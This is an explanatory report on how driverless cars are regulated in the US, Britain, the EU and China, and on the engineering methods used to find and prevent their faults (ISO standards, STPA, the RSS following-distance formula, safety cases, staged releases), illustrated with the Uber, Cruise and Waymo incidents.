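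Congress has still not passed a law dedicated to the safety of driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would set federal safety requirements, allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on automated vehicles.

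A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes a party-line split over states' powers. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

A national rule would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state, and supporters argue that faster deployment would save lives. Opponents fear losing the power over permits that California used in the freeway order. If a law had removed that power, the decision could have been left to NHTSA, which had not issued a permit that it could restrict.

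Driverless lorries had much broader support. A House committee approved a framework for them by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). It was part of a $580 billion highway bill that the full House never voted on. In *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, Land Line expects Congress to extend the existing highway law and leave the subject to the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

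### Who answers when nobody is driving

Traffic police are used to fining a driver, but Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator, so officers there can cite the company. In California, an officer can now give a company a notice of noncompliance. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.

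The Californian notice is weaker than an ordinary ticket. According to the Assembly briefing, it carries no set penalty and the police need not send the DMV a copy, so the system relies on the company to report itself. A driver who gets enough tickets loses their licence, but a company faces no fixed consequence however many notices it gets. The notices may be most useful as evidence, since the DMV can restrict a permit if they reveal a pattern.

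An injured person can sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. California makes companies prove that they could pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Showing what went wrong is harder, because the company holds the logs and an expert has to interpret them. Koopman and Widen propose holding a computer driver to a human driver's standard of care, which would make this easier. The victim would only have to show, for example, that the car ran a red light, without finding the error in the code.

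Courts have had few chances to rule on these questions. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged. Settlements can compensate victims quickly, but they set no precedent.

Criminal law has the largest gap. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash. The test operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A driverless car has no operator to charge. Prosecutors could try to prove that the company was criminally negligent, but many people usually contribute to a software fault, and it may be that none of them knew enough to be guilty. A remote assistant who gives a car a wrong answer could be the easiest person to blame, even if the company's design made the mistake likely.

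### Britain, Europe and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this gap by requiring a company to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the system is driving, a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator takes on duties such as responding to breakdowns.

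The Act requires cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than that of the average driver. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can also be liable. The offence covers conduct like Cruise's statements to officials in 2023.

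The Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommended the British reform, began their review earlier in the month of the Tempe crash, so the crash did not cause the reform. Most of the Act needs further regulations before it takes effect. In 2025 the government planned to start pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

The European Union requires an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Its 2022 rules for fully automated cars limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year, and national governments decide where the cars may drive. A new directive on defective products, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, also covers software. It allows a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, which would help a victim who cannot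 interpret a company's logs.

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules planned to vote in June 2026 on its first general regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require developers to produce a safety case and monitor their cars in service. The forum's rules bind only the countries that apply them, and most of the rules depend on an approval system that the United States does not take part in.

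In China, cities have often made rules before the national government. Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for a crash that is the car's fault, but they can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. National authorities still control how fast the industry grows. After Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan, the authorities stopped issuing new Level 4 licences to any company. California's freeway order was much narrower, since it restricted one company on one type of road.

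| Place | Permission needed before driverless service | Who answers for the car's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | None beyond the company's written statements and a plan for dealing with police | The company operating the car |
| California | A DMV permit, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry the public | The company, though police notices carry no set penalty |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Authorisation of the vehicle and a licensed operator | The authorised company or the operator |
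| European Union | Approval of the vehicle type, then national permission | Depends on national law |
| Shenzhen | Government approval | The owner or manager, who may recover the cost from the manufacturer |

### Permission first or correction afterwards

Some of these systems require a company to satisfy a regulator before it launches, while others let it launch and correct defects later. The best argument for the second approach is that a test programme cannot prove a car safe. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for an ordinary car. Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about 0.2 police-reported crashes. A car ten times as dangerous would average two, but would still have a 13% chance of completing the test without any.

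California's record supports this argument. The state approved Cruise's driverless service before the 2023 accident. In 2024 its Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry passengers on freeways and refused Los Angeles' request for hearings on disputed facts, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Neither approval process revealed the faults that appeared later. Waymo's cars have had a low crash rate in Phoenix, even though Arizona requires very little in advance. This supports RAND's case against waiting for nearly perfect cars.

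Supporters of requiring permission can cite the Tempe accident. Uber moved its cars from California, which required a permit, to Arizona, which did not, and later cut the crew in each car from two people to one without needing anyone's approval. An Arizona panel of the kind the NTSB recommended would have had an obvious reason to question that change. But it is far from certain that California's permit requirement would have prevented the accident, because Uber obtained a permit there in 2017 and the state's rules did not require a second person in the car.

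The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents American lorry drivers, also wants checks in advance. It asked for "rigorous oversight" in place of "unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Its members could lose work to driverless lorries, but its complaint has some merit even in California. The DMV must be satisfied that a car poses no unreasonable risk, but much of what it reviews is the company's own certification, and it does not have to consult outside experts.

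Permits seem most useful after they are granted, because the regulator can withdraw one and make the company prove that it has fixed a fault. Under recall law, by contrast, NHTSA must establish a defect before it can force a company to act, and the company's cars can stay on the road while the agency investigates. The DMV took Waymo off California's freeways six days after its cars entered the construction closure near Burlingame. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, and more than a year later it was still trying to find out whether Waymo's remedy had worked.

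## What engineers changed and what they can still prevent

A regulator can make a company prove that it has fixed a fault, but engineers have to find the fix. They use different methods for different kinds of fault, and a method that works for one kind can miss another completely.

| Fault class | Main methods | What engineers or managers do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component | ISO 26262 | Make dangerous failures rare, and keep the car able to stop when a part fails |
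| Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448, independent braking | Search for situations the design cannot handle, and add a backup for the ones they miss |
| Missing or wrong rule | STPA, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, regression tests | Work out which actions are dangerous in which situations, and write rules against them |
| Operational error | STPA, limits on roads and weather | Arrange the work so that one person's mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone |
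| Organisational failure | Safety cases, staged release, halting criteria | Decide in advance what evidence is enough to launch and what is enough to stop |

Some of these methods are published standards, which show that experts agreed on a procedure. There is much less evidence about whether cars built that way crash less.

### Broken parts and inadequate designs

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards, such as brakes that do not respond, and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. In a driverless car, they generally have to assume that nobody could. The ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, random hardware faults should make a given safety function fail no more than about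 once in 100 million hours. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, or 13 million hours at an average of 15 mph, so at that rate it could have one such failure about every seven and a half years.

The standard also covers software bugs, such as the rounding error that shut down Pony AI's system before its 2021 crash. Pony AI corrected the error in only three cars, too few to show whether the repair worked.

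Investigators found no broken component in either the Tempe or the San Francisco accident. That may be partly because the industry has become good at preventing such faults, but it also shows the limits of the standard. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the Israeli driving-automation company Mobileye, point out that a car with perfect hardware and no bugs can still crash if it makes bad driving decisions.

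ISO 21448, whose first edition came out in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, deals with performance insufficiencies. It classifies situations as known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe or unknown unsafe. Engineers reduce the known unsafe situations by improving the design or keeping the car out of them, and they search for unsafe situations that nobody has thought of yet. Uber would have had to classify pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings as a known unsafe situation, because it was already training its operators to watch for them.

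A software change can also move a situation from one set to another. Waymo's cars may well have handled stopped school buses safely until the August 2025 release. Engineers therefore have to recheck the "safe" set after each release.

According to Liu and colleagues, both Cruise and Aurora have described safety programmes that cover these two kinds of fault. Cruise's programme did not prevent the dragging in San Francisco, but nobody outside the company knows how many other failures it prevented.

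### STPA and a stopped school bus

Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works. Engineers first name the harm they want to prevent and the dangerous situations that lead to it. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each action, including staff, managers and software. For each action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to skip it, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for the causes of these dangerous actions and omissions and write a constraint to block each cause.

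In this example, the harm is an injured child, and the dangerous situation is a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Ends its stop too soon | It estimates that it is blocking the bus | Stay stopped until the arm folds away |
| Remote assistant | Reports that the signals are off when they are on | The picture is unclear | Require confirmation of any "no" |
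| Operations staff | Leave cars running near schools after repeated violations | Nobody has decided how many violations are too many | Set a number before the school year starts |
| Managers | Release new software too early | The tests did not include a long wait at a bus | Repeat that test for every release |

The first two rows match the fault in Waymo's December 2025 recall and the wrong answer in Austin the following month. The other two are plausible, but the public record does not establish them.

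NHTSA's questions to Waymo in December 2025 show that at least what the table's second row describes was foreseeable, although such a table is easy to write in hindsight.

In its recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo stressed that the sensors for avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. Those sensors are a useful second layer of protection, but a weak reason to tolerate the fault that let the cars pass, because a bus can hide a child until the last moment.

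STPA gives no probabilities, so it does not show which row to fix first. Its results also depend on who draws the diagram. ISO 21448 includes guidance on using STPA. There seems to be no study of whether driverless cars crash less when their developers use it.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's attempt to turn careful driving into mathematics. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle in front:

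d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

Here d is the gap in metres, v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the vehicle in front, both in metres per second. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The rates a, b and B are in metres per second squared.

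If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), with ρ = 0.5, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8, the car behind travels 7.9 metres before it brakes and another 34.0 metres while stopping. The car in front stops in 14.1 metres, so the gap must be at least 27.8 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than B. The result depends heavily on the assumed values:

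| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 metres |
| The vehicle in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 30.7 metres |
| The car behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 59.3 metres |
| Ice limits the car behind to braking at 1 m/s² | 129.9 metres |

The third row adds one second, the delay Uber had built into its emergency braking. A car that always allowed for the fourth row would be of little use on a dry road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) therefore proposes dividing the operational design domain into small segments, each with its own limits. The car must then recognise its current segment, which is hard when it cannot measure the grip of the road ahead or the exact state of its own brakes.

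Koopman and colleagues, who were working on a joint project to check and improve RSS, also found that the formula can fail when the car behind has the better brakes. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 20 m/s, responds in 0.5 seconds without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car in front is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 6.9 metres because it compares only the cars' final positions. But the cars get 9.1 metres closer before their speeds match, so they collide before either has stopped. The original proof had assumed that the car in front brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected formula.

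### What the formula leaves out

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If everyone behaves within its assumptions, only a sensing failure can lead to a crash, according to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020). That is a large exception. In Tempe, the software repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary, so an RSS check using the same information would probably have found no danger until she was almost in the car's lane.

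Pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles are a harder problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run into the road. Without some such assumption, a car would have to crawl past every parked van. But children do run out, as one did in Santa Monica, and the assumption is much less reasonable outside a school at drop-off time than on an empty street at midnight.

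*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments for Automated Vehicle* (2023) criticises the Mobileye team for not disclosing the basis for such criteria or how it had assessed the remaining risk. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about other road users for developers to consider. IEEE warns that following the standard's companion guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

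Mobileye has used RSS in its own test fleet. Neither that use nor the proof shows how many crashes the rule prevents on real roads.

### A second system that can brake

A simple safety rule can also check more complicated software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the main program normally drives. If the car breaks an RSS condition, a simpler program takes over and brakes, then hands back control once the car is clearly safe again.

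A second program protects against bad planning, but if both programs use the same list of objects, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from it. Volvo's factory braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, was more independent because it had its own sensors. It prevented the collision in most of Volvo's simulations.

After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own system. It also put a second operator back in each test car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time, according to the NTSB. These changes directly addressed what had gone wrong, but Uber did relatively little further driving before selling its self-driving division to Aurora, so its road record is weak evidence of whether they worked.

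Ordinary cars provide better evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that automatic emergency braking with a forward-collision warning roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27%, but made no clear difference on unlit roads at night. The benefit for a driverless car would probably be smaller, since its main software is never distracted. An oversensitive backup braking system could also cause rear-end collisions by braking unnecessarily.

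In November 2023, after a collision in San Francisco, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The company never carried passengers without a driver again, so the change had no real test on the road.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman led the writing of the original draft. The standard lists the subjects a safety case has to cover, but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design.

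A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that someone can check. For example, the claim that a car will not pass a stopped school bus might depend on its cameras detecting the stop arm, its planning software keeping the car stopped, and its remote assistants answering correctly. After the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, a company with such a case would have to re-examine the claim about remote assistants and every conclusion that relied on it.

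Waymo published its approach to safety in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) and its guidelines for approving a launch in Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues' *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The company uses twelve criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to make that decision. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside summary of Waymo's process, describes Waymo's acceptance criteria as predicted values until deployment.

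BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how the company used a safety framework to develop and release its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper's examples are not fully realistic, especially their numbers, so outsiders cannot use them to check BMW's decision to release the system.

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts from nine companies in Europe and Asia. The experts said they used test results, mileage, legal requirements and engineering judgement to decide when a system was ready. One used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough". Two said established arguments were hard to apply to learned software. Seven of the nine experts were contacts of the researchers, and none was based in the United States, so the interviews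 may not reflect practice at the American robotaxi companies.

Koopman and Widen want companies to follow industry standards because it takes too long to measure a death rate directly. This is a good reason to require a safety case before launch. A safety case is weaker evidence that the car is safe, since Waymo had published its safety case method before its school-bus, flood and freeway recalls. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that its safety work as a whole is effective, but nobody can tell how much the safety case contributed.

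### Staged release and regression tests

One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues described staged releases, with a mileage target for each phase. Sending an update to a few cars first works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones.

The school-bus fault would have been hard to catch in a staged rollout. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's schools recorded 19 illegal passes in about 13 weeks, and The Straits Times reports six more in Atlanta. Together, that is about two a week, or one per million miles. A first stage with 5% of the fleet would have driven 100,000 miles a week and taken ten weeks, on average, to produce one recorded pass. In July, the cars would have met hardly any school buses, however far they drove.

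Waymo's gradual rollout did not catch the fault, because the first event the company knew of happened after the new software was in broad use. A mileage target should probably come with a target for specific encounters, such as 500 stopped school buses.

Regression tests can supply some of those encounters before a release. Engineers turn an incident into a test and run it on every later version to check that the fault has not returned. A good test varies the incident, because software can pass an exact replay and still fail when the bus is on the other side of the road. Waymo filled gaps in its simulation tests with cases from road testing, but its later recalls show that the tests still missed important cases or did not reproduce them well enough.

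Some faults are hard to turn into tests. One expert told Song and colleagues about occasional critical failures that engineers struggle to reproduce. Another said that a learned model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests on the compressed version.

### Limits on driving and criteria for stopping

Keeping cars off certain roads, or out of certain weather, can prevent crashes there even when nobody understands the fault. But the fault remains and can reappear when the limit is lifted. Waymo began driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, and had stopped them twice by November 2026 because of cars entering work zones.

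A company also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop. When Waymo refused to pause operations at school times in Austin, the school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Waymo cited its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians in a statement to KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025), but a fault around school buses would barely affect that rate.

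A rule set in advance could have settled the dispute. Suppose Waymo had agreed to stop driving in Austin at school times after any week with two or more confirmed illegal passes. If its cars illegally passed a bus only once in ten weeks on average, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in 210 weeks. At the 1.5 passes a week that Austin recorded, it would take effect after two or three weeks on average. Waymo could dispute the threshold of two, but only before it knew what a pause would cost.

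None of the operators discussed here appears to have published such a threshold. A rule that halts a fleet also needs exceptions for how the cars stop, since hundreds of robotaxis pulling over at once could block the streets. For most faults, it would be enough to ban the cars from the affected road or during the affected hours.

### Does end-to-end learning help?

Many of these methods assume that engineers can see what the software has recognised, but a pure end-to-end network does not show this. Liu and colleagues regard such networks as black boxes whose failures are hard to predict, and warn that the networks can fail in routine driving as well as in rare cases.

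The main argument for end-to-end learning is that a car may not need to label an object to avoid it. In Tempe, Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian's movement because her label had changed, and a network without labels could not fail in that way. It might also learn general patterns that let it respond correctly to many unusual situations, for which engineers would otherwise have to write hundreds of rules.

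But situations that are rare on the road also seldom appear in training data. Developers hope to fill this gap with "world models", networks that learn to generate realistic driving scenes. Song and colleagues caution that these scenes are useful for testing only if they are realistic and engineers can control them.

Koopman and colleagues argue that a separate program that blocks dangerous commands can protect people even when nobody has fully validated the main software. But that program still has to locate pedestrians, so the company needs a second perception system that does not share the first one's blind spots.

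There is currently better evidence that faults in end-to-end systems are hard to trace than that these systems handle rare cases better. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault within weeks, in software that seems to have been at least partly modular, but their repair did not stop the violations. No public study compares the crash rates of modular and end-to-end systems on the same roads. A developer with both could test them on the same few hundred recorded incidents and publish how often each failed and how long its engineers took to find out why.
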